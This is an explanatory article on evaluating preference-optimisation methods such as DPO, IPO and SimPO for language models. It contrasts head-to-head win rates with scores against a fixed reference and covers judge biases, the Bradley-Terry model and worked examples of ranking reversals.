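# Comparing alignment training objectives: head-to-head tests and scoring against a fixed reference

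## Preference optimisation and how its results are judged

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. It comes late in training, when the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many mathematical objectives for it, usually claiming that the new one outperforms earlier ones.

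To compare two loss functions (the quantities that training drives down), a researcher can train two copies of one model on the same judgements, using a different loss for each. In a head-to-head test, somebody chooses between the two models' responses to the same prompts. In a fixed-reference test, each model is set against the same third opponent and the two scores are compared. The two designs can disagree, and both test the trained models directly but the losses only indirectly. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) report in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that published advantages often disappear after tuning.

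### The starting model and the preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Training on large amounts of raw text produces a model that continues text. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of good example responses, so that the model answers a question instead of continuing it. Preference optimisation usually starts from the resulting checkpoint, and a comparison of losses should start every training run from the same one.

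Supervised fine-tuning gives a model only good responses to copy, whereas a preference pair contrasts a preferred response y_w (w for "winning") with a rejected response y_l (l for "losing") to the same prompt x. For one of their tasks in *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used Reddit posts as prompts and summaries of the posts as responses. In their general recipe, the starting model writes both responses and people pick the better one, though they add that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset than gather new labels. Pairs can also be made without human involvement. For some of their experiments in *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) had the starting model write five responses to each prompt, scored them with a separate ranking model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

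All these judgements are training data. Evaluation needs new judgements of the finished models' responses to new prompts, often from a different judge.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Many of the losses, and many of the ways of scoring the results, rest on one old statistical model of paired contests. The Bradley-Terry model gives each contestant a single number, its strength s, and sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

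where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Put differently, the log-odds of winning equal the difference in strengths. The contestants can be chess players, single responses or whole models.

Suppose A has strength 1.1, B has 0 and C has −0.7. The odds that A beats B are e^1.1, or about 3 to 1, so A wins about 75% of the time. The odds that B beats C are about 2 to 1, so B wins about 67% of the time. Multiplying the two odds gives A about 6 to 1 against C, or 86%, even if A and C have never been compared directly. Adding 10 to all three strengths would not change these odds, because the formula uses only the differences between strengths.

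A single score per contestant cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences contain such cycles, for instance when different attributes decide different comparisons.

### What the losses compute

Before 2023 the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers fitted a separate reward model r(x, y) to the preference pairs, with the rewards in the place of Bradley-Terry strengths, and then trained the language model to maximise

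$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π_θ is the model being trained and π_ref, the training reference, is a frozen model, normally a copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the output distribution of π_θ has moved from that of π_ref, and β > 0 sets how heavily this movement is penalised. The penalty is meant to keep the trained model in the region where the reward model is still accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a handful of high-reward answers.

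DPO, short for direct preference optimisation, does without the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result: the model that maximises the expression above is the training reference with each response reweighted by its reward,

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two models' probabilities. It is easiest to write with a log-ratio ρ for each response and, for each pair, the gap h between the two log-ratios:

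$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x), \qquad h = \rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)$$

The log-ratio says how much more, or less, probable a response has become under the trained model than it was under the training reference. The DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\,\log \sigma(\beta h)\,]$$

𝔼 is the average over the preference pairs. The loss for one pair is −log σ(βh), which falls as h grows. The loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes less probable, if the rejected one loses probability faster.

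IPO (identity preference optimisation) keeps the gap and changes what training does with it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, were worried about pairs whose label always points the same way, as it must when a dataset holds one label per pair. Under Bradley-Terry a response that always wins has an infinite lead in reward, so the DPO loss keeps pulling h upwards and no value of β stops it. Their loss sets a finite target instead:

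$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The parameter τ plays the part of β, and a larger τ means a smaller target and a trained model closer to its reference. (The original formula has a further factor τ in front of the square, which *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) and other later papers leave out. It rescales the loss without moving its minimum.)

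A numerical example with a single pair illustrates the difference. If β and τ are both 0.1, the IPO target is a gap of 5.

| Change since the start of training | Gap h | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: trained model equals training reference | 0 | 0.69 | 25 |
| y_w ten times as probable, y_l a tenth as probable | 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| y_w a hundred times as probable, y_l a hundredth as probable | 9.2 | 0.34 | 17.7 |

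Moving from the second row to the third lowers the DPO loss but steeply raises the IPO loss. Two models trained on this same pair, one with each loss, would end up at different distances from their starting point.

SimPO, the objective of Meng and colleagues, removes the training reference from the formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\,\log \sigma(\beta\, a(y_w) - \beta\, a(y_l) - \gamma)\,], \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}$$

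The length |y| is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response, so a(y) is the response's average log-probability per token. Without that division, long responses would tend to score lower, since every extra token lowers the total. The margin γ > 0 is the lead that the preferred response should have. Suppose the preferred response averages −1.0 per token and the rejected one −1.2, with β = 2 and γ = 0.5. The preferred response then leads by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is less than the margin. The loss is 0.74, compared with 0.69 if the lead equalled the margin.

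The argument for this design is that the finished model generates answers without a training reference. DPO can greatly raise a preferred response's probability relative to the reference and still leave it less probable than the rejected response, if it was very improbable to begin with. The quantity SimPO optimises is close to the one that governs generation. Storing and running one model instead of two also saves memory and computation. The starting model still matters because training begins there, but no term in the loss keeps the trained model close to it. To keep it close, Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, preference data that cover many domains, and the general robustness of language models to new data. Gorbatovski and colleagues remark that SimPO can also be read as having a uniform training reference. A model that gave every token the same probability would add the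 same constant to both responses' average log-probabilities, and the constant would cancel.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of the same name that learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. The method compares each response's log-ratio, measured against the training reference, with a baseline that estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted. To run KTO on the same data as DPO, the paper splits each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. It describes this assumption as naive, since the rejected response in a close comparison may still be good.

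### Two things called the reference model

Papers on preference optimisation use "reference" for two different things. The training reference is a model whose probabilities for responses already in the dataset are used in the loss, and no judge reads its output. The evaluation reference is a fixed opponent whose responses a judge compares with those of the model being tested. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, call π_ref the reference policy and later measure win rates against human-written "reference summaries". *RainbowPO* (2024) describes a benchmark score as the share of times a judge prefers a model's outputs to those of "a reference model", in this case GPT-4 Turbo. SimPO's subtitle calls its reward "reference-free" because the reward uses no training reference, but its main results are scores against an evaluation reference.

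Changing the training reference changes the trained model, whereas changing the scoring reference changes only the model's score. The two need separate names, especially because one checkpoint can serve as both. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, describes win rates against either GPT-4 or the supervised fine-tuned model from which training began. If the loss was DPO and the opponent is that fine-tuned model, the judge is comparing the trained model with the same model that the loss was holding it close to.

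The starting model and the training reference are usually the same model too, though the formulas don't require this. When Rafailov and colleagues had no fine-tuned model that matched their preference data, they made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on only the preferred responses.

### From verdicts to a win rate

The basic measurement is the same whichever opponent a researcher chooses. Two contestants respond to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better response or calls a tie. The win rate is the number of wins plus half the number of ties, divided by the number of prompts, so two equal contestants score 50%. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) instead plots win rates with ties left out, which moves any uneven result further from 50%.

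The judge is often a language model, which is given the prompt and both responses as text and told to choose the better one. The order of the responses can decide its verdict. Zheng and colleagues measured this by having GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each of a set of questions and showing every pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Both were inconsistent mostly because they favoured whichever answer came first. These judges date from 2023, and the similarity of the answers made the test hard. *Judging the Judges* (April 2026) still lists swapping the order as the most common defence against this bias.

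A made-up example shows the effect of swapping the order in which a judge reads two responses. Out of 100 prompts, the judge prefers model A on 35 and model B on 25, and on the other 40 it picks whichever response it reads first. A's win rate is 75% if A always comes first and 35% if B does. If the judge instead sees each pair in both orders, and a win counts only when the two verdicts agree, the 40 undecided prompts become ties. Counting each tie as half a win, A scores 35 + 20 = 55%. Without the ties, A wins 35 of 60, or 58%. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes the same rule, with an inconsistent pair of verdicts recorded as a tie. Calling the judge once per prompt, in random order, takes half as many calls and also gives 55% on average, with some extra noise from the draw.

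The swap does not correct a language-model judge's other biases, the best known of which is a preference for longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. A judge may also favour text that it wrote itself, though Zheng and colleagues had too little data to establish this. Judgements also depend on the prompt, so naming GPT-4 as the judge does not fully describe an evaluation. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and switched to a prompt that also asked which summary was more concise.

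Human judges are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed among themselves, and agreement at that level is the usual justification for using a model instead. However, individual biases partly cancel out in a large enough panel of people, while a single language model applies the same biases to every prompt. If the model favours longer responses and one of the two losses happens to produce them, adding more prompts will make the result more precise but won't remove the bias.

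### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Two benchmarks have made scoring against a fixed reference routine in this literature. Each consists of a set of prompts, one stored set of responses from a fixed opponent, and a language-model judge. To evaluate a new model, a researcher generates its responses to the prompts and runs the judge to get a score to report alongside other researchers' scores.

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts from five datasets. Its first version scored models against responses from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. AlpacaEval 2 replaced that reference with the stronger GPT-4 Turbo, as *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) explains. GPT-4 Turbo is also the default judge, so by default it compares its own responses with those of the model being tested. The benchmark reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024)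 describes. A logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two responses. The length-controlled win rate is the average of those predictions with the effect of length removed.

Arena-Hard draws its prompts from crowd-sourced data and uses an automatic filter to keep difficult ones. Version 0.1, which Meng and colleagues used in 2024, has 500 prompts, mostly technical problems. The scoring reference is GPT-4-0314, an early release of GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo is again the judge.

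Chatbot Arena, the voting platform that Zheng and colleagues introduced, compares models directly. A visitor puts one question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge instead compares each model with a version of GPT-4, and the researcher infers how a DPO model compares with a SimPO model from their two scores.

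## What each design measures

Inferring a direct result from two benchmark scores means using two measured quantities to stand in for a third that nobody measured.

### The quantities

Let μ(x, y, y′) be the probability that a given judge prefers response y to response y′ on prompt x, with a tie counting one half. The win rate of model A over model B is the average of this probability over the test prompts and over the responses that the two models write:

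$$W(A,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A,\;y'\sim\pi_B}\,[\,\mu(x,y,y')\,]$$

A head-to-head test estimates W(A, B), the probability that A beats B on a random prompt. A result above 50% ranks A first.

In a fixed-reference test nobody compares A with B. The researcher estimates W(A, R) and W(B, R), where R is the scoring reference, and treats the sign of the difference

$$\Delta = W(A,R) - W(B,R)$$

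as a ranking. If A beats R on 60% of prompts and B beats R on 55%, Δ is 5 points. That does not mean that A beats B 55% of the time, and the direct result can even favour B.

Two papers on best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks one, define the win rate in this general way. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the reference is whatever model "specifies the opponent", and the definition needs no Bradley-Terry assumption, because W(A, R) is an average of verdicts and exists even if preferences run in cycles. An assumption of that kind is needed only to predict W(A, B) from W(A, R) and W(B, R). *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) starts with the training reference as the opponent and then allows any other, giving AlpacaEval's use of GPT-4 as the practical reason.

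*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that preference data alone cannot support a score for a model that doesn't depend on a choice of opponent. The paper requires a measure to respect the judges' preferences and to weight each response by how likely the model is to produce it. Only win rates against some opponent, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, satisfy both requirements. Under Bradley-Terry, average reward is also a rescaled comparison with an opponent. The reward of a response minus the reward of some fixed response y₀ is the log-odds that the response beats y₀, so average reward is the average log-odds of beating y₀, shifted by a constant.

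A head-to-head test is a special case of a fixed-reference test, with B as the reference. B scores 50% against itself, so Δ becomes W(A, B) − 50%. The two designs differ in whether the opponent is one of the models the conclusion is about.

With more than two objectives, a researcher can compare every pair. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reports a grid of win rates for each of three base models, Llama, Mistral and Zephyr. Its proposed objective, RDPO, which also learns from ratings of the responses, has a high win rate against every alternative on all three. W(A, B) and W(B, A) should add up to 100%, but the paired entries do not, because the judge compared each pair of models twice, independently. The mismatch gives a rough idea of the noise in the verdicts.

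The number of head-to-head pairings grows quickly as models are added. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compares its method with nine others, including DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. Testing these ten models head to head would require 45 pairings, but scoring them against a common reference requires only ten scores. The paper uses AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which score models against a common reference.

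### Ties

*PORT* (2026) scores its models against a supervised fine-tuned baseline. Some papers count a tie as half a win, but *PORT* drops ties, along with verdicts that change with the order of the responses. It then divides the remaining wins by the total of remaining wins and losses.

In a head-to-head test, the two rules always agree on who won: under either, A scores above 50% exactly when it has more wins than losses. Against a reference they can disagree. Take two invented models, each judged against R on 100 prompts:

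| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties count one half | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 20 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| B | 54 | 5 | 41 | 56.5% | 56.8% |

B leads if ties count as one half, but A leads if ties are dropped. Dropping ties leaves 50 prompts where A either beat or lost to R, and 95 where B did, so the two percentages describe performance on different sets of prompts. Counting ties as one half keeps all 100 prompts in both scores.

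### The starting model as opponent

A score against the starting model shows whether preference training helped. At 50% the judge likes the trained model's responses no better than the ones it could already write, and below 50% training made the responses worse in the judge's eyes. A head-to-head test between two trained models cannot detect either case:

| Case | A against starting model | B against starting model | A against B |
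|---|---|---|---|
| Both improved | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Both deteriorated | 35% | 35% | 50% |

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained 13-billion-parameter models on several datasets and had GPT-4 compare them with a supervised fine-tuned baseline. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, with human labels, the DPO model scored 43.9% and the IPO model 43.7%. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, they scored 59.8% and 62.1%. The two objectives scored similarly on both datasets, but both models lost to the baseline on the dialogues. A near-even result in a direct comparison of the two models would not have revealed those losses.

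A win over the starting model also doesn't show whether another objective would have done better, and two models with equal scores against it can still differ in quality. Suppose the judge ranks responses from model A, model B and the starting model on 100 prompts. On 70 of them, it ranks A's response first, B's second and the starting model's last. On the other 30, it ranks the starting model's first, A's second and B's last. A and B both score 70% against the starting model, but A beats B on every prompt.

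A high score also doesn't show that the model has learned to write anything new. Suppose the starting model writes N responses and a selector with the same preferences as the judge keeps the best one. That response beats another response from the starting model with probability N/(N + 1), because the best of N + 1 responses from the same distribution is equally likely to be any of them. Picking the best of four responses therefore gives an 80% win rate over the starting model without any training. This calculation requires both sides' responses to come from the same model. For an arbitrary opponent such as GPT-4, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* needs an added condition on how far the opponent's distribution differs from the starting model's, and its guarantee improves more slowly as N grows.

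The starting model also changes between experiments, and the scale of the scores changes with it. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compares DPO with a new objective, MMPO, by scoring each trained model against the instruction-tuned model of its own size. With MMPO, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 62% and an eight-billion-parameter one scored 63.4%. The paper warns that such figures are not comparable across sizes, since each model was scored against a different one. At the larger size, where both objectives were scored against the same model, DPO's best result was 64.5%, 1.1 points above MMPO's.

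### A human-written or dataset answer as opponent

Many datasets contain an answer to each prompt, and scoring a model against those answers shows whether it matches the data. A model that imitated the data's writers perfectly would score 50%, because no judge could tell its responses from theirs. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers trains the model to imitate the writers. A score well above 50% means the judge prefers the model's responses to the examples.

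Beating a fixed reference means more when the reference answers are good. Rafailov and colleagues used human-written summaries as the reference for one task, but for dialogue they used the preferred responses in a public dataset, which an unidentified language model had written. A "preferred" response was only judged better than one alternative. In one of their examples, the user asks what 7 plus 2 is, and the dataset's preferred response is 11. The DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4, the judge, chose the dataset's answer, calling it direct and accurate. The reference and the judge were both wrong on this prompt, which lowered the DPO model's score.

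When answers are stored, R is also narrower than the notation implies. There is usually one answer per prompt, so the score measures performance against that text rather than against everything its writer might have produced. The same is true of the stored GPT-4 responses in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

### An outside model as opponent

When R is a model from another developer, researchers can use the score to see how a trained model compares with other systems. To tell whether preference training helped, they also need to score the starting model.

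Two results for Llama 3 models with eight billion parameters illustrate why a win rate has to be read against its opponent. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a length-controlled win rate of 24.3% for a DPO model on AlpacaEval 2, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* reports a length-controlled win rate of 64.5% for DPO on AlpacaEval's prompts, but against the instruction-tuned baseline. The training runs also differ, so the gap does not isolate the opponent's effect. Still, the 24.3% does not mean that training failed, and the 64.5% does not show that the model is better than GPT-4 Turbo.

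*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* trained three models from one checkpoint:

| Objective | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.9% | 24.3% | 55.9% |
| DPO plus supervised training on preferred responses | 21.9% | 26.1% | 56.3% |
| HyPO, the paper's proposal | 28.5% | 28.8% | 60.4% |

HyPO leads on every measure. Adding the supervised term to DPO does not improve its raw win rate, but it improves the length-corrected win rate by almost two points. The last column, unlike the win rates, measures how well the probabilities a model assigns to responses agree with known preferences, and it requires no newly written responses. *Preference learning made easy* objects to such measures because the model may be very unlikely to write either of the responses being compared.

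A common scale also suits experiments that vary something by degrees. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* compared objectives in a head-to-head grid, but used win rates against GPT-4 to track performance as noise in the ratings increased. Head-to-head tests would have required a separate test for each pair of noise levels a reader might want to compare.

### DPO and PPO in 2023

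When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they used both designs to compare it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then the standard algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF. They started both training runs from the same version of GPT-J, an open language model, already trained on human-written summaries of Reddit posts.

In the fixed-reference test, GPT-4 compared each model's summary with a human-written summary of the same post. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, which was PPO's best setting. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of the next token. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from its unmodified probabilities. According to the paper, DPO's β had hardly been tuned, so 61% may understate what DPO could do.

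On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons against the dataset's reference summaries and PPO won 26%, again at temperature 0. DPO's lead grew from 4 points to 10, but both win rates fell well below 50%. Both the prompts and the reference summaries had changed, so the drop could come from the models doing worse on unfamiliar text, stronger reference summaries, or both.

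The direct comparison was part of a study meant to check GPT-4's verdicts against people's. Three contestants each met PPO at temperature 0 on Reddit posts. Twenty-five volunteers, who were students, recent graduates or visitors at Stanford, chose the better summary in each pair. GPT-4 judged with a simple prompt and with the one that also asks for concision. The figures give each contestant's win rate over PPO at temperature 0:

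| Contestant | People | GPT-4, concise prompt | GPT-4, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| Starting model, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

The head-to-head results only partly match the order from the reference-based scores. DPO beat PPO when people or the concise prompt judged, but PPO won under the simple prompt. The concise prompt gives the most direct check because it also produced the reference-based scores of 61% and 57%, and both designs rank DPO first under it. That agreement is weak evidence, though. The DPO comparison used 150 pairs of summaries, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, and neither 54% (concise prompt) nor 47% (simple prompt) is clearly different from an even match. The human figure is firmer because two people were assigned to each pair, though two opinions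 on one pair are less informative than opinions on two different pairs.

All three judges agree on the order in the lopsided contests but not in the close one, where people also disagreed more with each other. Two people gave the same verdict on 65% of the DPO pairs, compared with 87% of the pairs comparing PPO at temperatures 1 and 0. On the DPO pairs, the judge using the simple prompt matched individual human verdicts slightly more often than the judge using the concise prompt, 70% against 67%, yet it picked the opposite overall winner from the human judges. Errors that mostly favour one side can shift a win rate across 50% even when the judge is right about most individual pairs.

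In the bottom row of the table, human judges compared one trained model, PPO, at two sampling temperatures. They preferred temperature 1 to temperature 0 only 17% of the time, a far larger effect than the difference between DPO and PPO. A win rate therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Against the human-written summaries, PPO at high temperatures could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO declined much less. A comparison at temperature 1 would have favoured DPO by more than its 4-point lead at temperature 0. Testing each model at its best temperature shows what it can do when well configured, while testing both at the same temperature shows how they behave under that setting.

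The two DPO results are also not a strict check on each other, because they used different sampling temperatures. DPO's 61% was measured at temperature 0, and its direct comparison with PPO at 0.25. On the news articles, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.25 lowered DPO's win rate by 5 points and PPO's by 3.

The same table can be read down a column as a fixed-reference test, with PPO at temperature 0 as R. People gave DPO a 58% win rate against R and the starting model 43%, which suggests that DPO improved on its starting point. No volunteer compared those two directly, so the evidence for that improvement is reference-based. The 58% is also a head-to-head result between DPO and PPO.

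### SRPO and four rivals

Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (SRPO), tested more objectives with both designs. SRPO trains one model both to write a response and to improve a response in its prompt. The loss favours responses that even the best reviser could improve only a little. At test time, the model can submit its first response or revise it one or more times.

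The competing methods were DPO, IPO, SimPO and RPO, which extends DPO with a supervised term on the preferred responses. All five training runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B and used the same preference data, and Choi and colleagues searched over learning rates and regularisation strengths for every method. GPT-4o judged responses to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own finished version of the same base model, instead of the benchmark's usual GPT-4 reference. A score of 50% therefore means that GPT-4o judged the results of the experimental training to be as good as those of Meta's.

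SRPO scored highest against that opponent, reaching 56% after one revision. The paper puts its lead over DPO and IPO at 4 points without revision and 6 points after one revision. The direct results also favour SRPO throughout:

| SRPO's win rate over | DPO | IPO | RPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model revises | 53.7% | 51.1% | 51.3% | 63.1% |
| Both models revise once | 67.5% | 57.5% | 58.3% | 74.9% |

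Both designs place SRPO first, but without revision the direct evidence for this is weak except against SimPO. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, which is more than SRPO's margin over IPO or RPO.

The order of the other four methods is harder to check because none was compared directly with another. Each was compared with SRPO, which can therefore serve as a second scoring reference, and SRPO's win rates against them imply the order IPO, RPO, DPO, SimPO, from best to worst. Only SimPO's last place is well separated from the rest. IPO and RPO differ by 0.2 points, or one prompt in 500. The paper reports a single 4-point lead for SRPO over both DPO and IPO when they are scored against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The direct results hint that IPO was the closer rival, but SRPO's win rates against the two differ by 2.6 points, which is too little to settle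 it.

The large margins after one revision need a different reading because only SRPO's loss trains a model to revise. The other models received their earlier response in the prompt, and in the paper's summarisation experiments DPO and IPO did not improve their text that way. When SRPO beats a revising DPO model 67.5% of the time, it is therefore partly beating a procedure that a DPO user would have no reason to adopt. A user choosing between the methods would want to compare SRPO's revised response with DPO's first attempt, but the direct tests pair only models with equal numbers of revisions. The scores against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cover each model at each number of revisions, so they allow that comparison, but only indirectly, through a third model.

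## Whether scores against a reference settle the direct comparison

Ranking A above B because A scored higher against R is an inference, and it rests on three premises:

1. Quality lies on one scale. Each response to a prompt has a single level of quality, and the better of two responses is the one with the higher level.
2. The judge applies one standard in every pairing, whether it is reading A against R, B against R or A against B.
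3. Averaging over prompts, and over the different responses a model might write, preserves the order.

### What the scores imply when the premises hold

If whole models follow the Bradley-Terry model, all three premises hold by assumption, and the two scores predict the direct result exactly. The log-odds that A beats R are s_A − s_R, and the log-odds that B beats R are s_B − s_R. Subtracting one from the other removes s_R:

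$$\log\frac{W(A,B)}{1-W(A,B)} = \log\frac{W(A,R)}{1-W(A,R)} - \log\frac{W(B,R)}{1-W(B,R)}$$

In practice, dividing one method's odds by the other's is enough to estimate the direct comparison. In the experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO scored 61% against the human-written summaries and PPO scored 57%, which are odds of 1.56 and 1.33. Their ratio is 1.18, so DPO should beat PPO about 54% of the time. GPT-4, using the same judging prompt, gave DPO 54% in the direct comparison. That figure was noisy, so the match is partly luck.

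When both scores are near 50%, the higher scorer's implied win rate in a direct test exceeds 50% by about the gap between the scores. When both are much higher or much lower, it exceeds 50% by more than the gap. HyPO and DPO scored 28.5% and 21.9% against GPT-4 Turbo, a gap of 6.6 points, and the Bradley-Terry model implies a 59% win rate for HyPO over DPO. Scores of 95% and 90%, a gap of 5 points, imply a 68% win rate.

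Bradley-Terry isn't needed to predict the order of A and B, because any rule by which a larger lead in strength means a larger chance of winning will give the same order. Thurstone's older model, for example, uses the normal curve where Bradley-Terry uses the logistic one. Scores of 61% and 57% against the reference give a predicted head-to-head win rate of 54% under both models, but scores of 95% and 90% give 64% under Thurstone's and 68% under Bradley-Terry. The choice of curve affects only the size of the predicted win, mostly when the scores are lopsided.

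### One scale and one standard

Suppose a judge looks at accuracy, brevity and tone, and prefers whichever response is better on two of the three. Three responses to one prompt rank as follows:

| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | R |
| Brevity | B | R | A |
| Tone | R | A | B |

A's response is better than B's on accuracy and tone. B's is better than R's on accuracy and brevity, and R's is better than A's on brevity and tone. B beats R and A loses to R, so the reference scores put B first, but in a direct comparison the judge picks A. The judge has done nothing erratic. It has a clear rule and follows it every time, but no single number per response can reproduce its verdicts. (Some training objectives, built for cyclic preferences, give up the single number altogether.)

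*Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) notes that language models also give intransitive verdicts when ranking search results for queries that require reasoning, where a document can be relevant in several valid ways. It also cites work linking intransitivity to smaller judges and to complex or subjective tasks. Many chat benchmark prompts are subjective in this way.

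The assumption that two scores share one standard fails most clearly when different judges produced them. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) extends Bradley-Terry by giving each judge k a sensitivity γ_k, which multiplies the difference in strength between two models. A judge with a high γ_k consistently prefers the stronger model even when the difference is small, while one with a γ_k near zero chooses almost at random. Suppose model A leads the reference R by 0.4 and model B leads it by 0.5, so B is stronger. A judge with sensitivity 2 gives A a score of 69%, and a judge with sensitivity 1 gives B a score of 62%. A reader who took these scores from two separate papers would wrongly rank A above B. Using one judge for both removes this particular error, because a fixed sensitivity multiplies both log-odds by the same factor.

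Even a single judge can apply different standards to different pairings. If R's responses are very long, length may decide most comparisons with R, while accuracy decides between A and B because their responses are similar in length. A single sensitivity therefore can't describe how the judge decides both kinds of comparison.

### Averages over prompts

The averaging premise can fail even if Bradley-Terry holds perfectly on every prompt. Suppose A beats R 95% of the time on half the prompts and 25% of the time on the other half, while B beats R 60% of the time on all of them:

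| Prompts | A against R | B against R | A against B, implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 95% | 60% | 92.7% |
| Second half | 25% | 60% | 18.2% |
| All | 60% | 60% | 55.4% |

A and B both score 60% against R overall, yet A beats B about 55% of the time. B scores 60% on each half, while A scores 95% on one and 25% on the other. Both gaps are 35 points, but A's lead on the first half is larger than its deficit on the second, because going from 60% to 95% multiplies the odds of winning by 12.7, while going from 60% to 25% divides them by 4.5. Scores against R compress large leads because a model that already wins 95% of the time can gain only 5 more points.

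A small change to the numbers reverses the order of the two scores. If A beats R only 15% of the time on the second half, its overall score drops to 55%, five points below B's, but A still beats B 51.6% of the time.

A model like A is plausible. Preference data that mostly reward lively, detailed answers could make a model much better at open-ended questions but worse at short factual ones, while a more cautious objective might improve both a little. Reporting scores by prompt type would show this difference, which a single average hides.

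### A full reversal with a perfectly consistent judge

Models usually sample their responses, so one model can answer the same prompt well on one occasion and badly on the next. Suppose that on a given prompt each of the three models writes one of three responses, all equally likely, with these levels of quality:

| Model | Possible qualities | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
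| R | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

The judge always prefers the higher-quality response, with no ties or contradictions. There is only one prompt, so averaging over prompts does not affect the result.

Each pair of models has nine equally likely pairings of responses. B's 8 beats all three of R's responses, its 6 beats two of them and its 1 beats none, so B scores 5/9 against R, or 55.6%. A's 9 beats all three, its 4 beats only the 3 and its 2 beats none, so A scores 4/9, or 44.4%, which is 11 points behind B. But in the direct comparison, A beats B 5/9 of the time, because A's 9 beats all three of B's responses and its 4 and 2 each beat B's 1.

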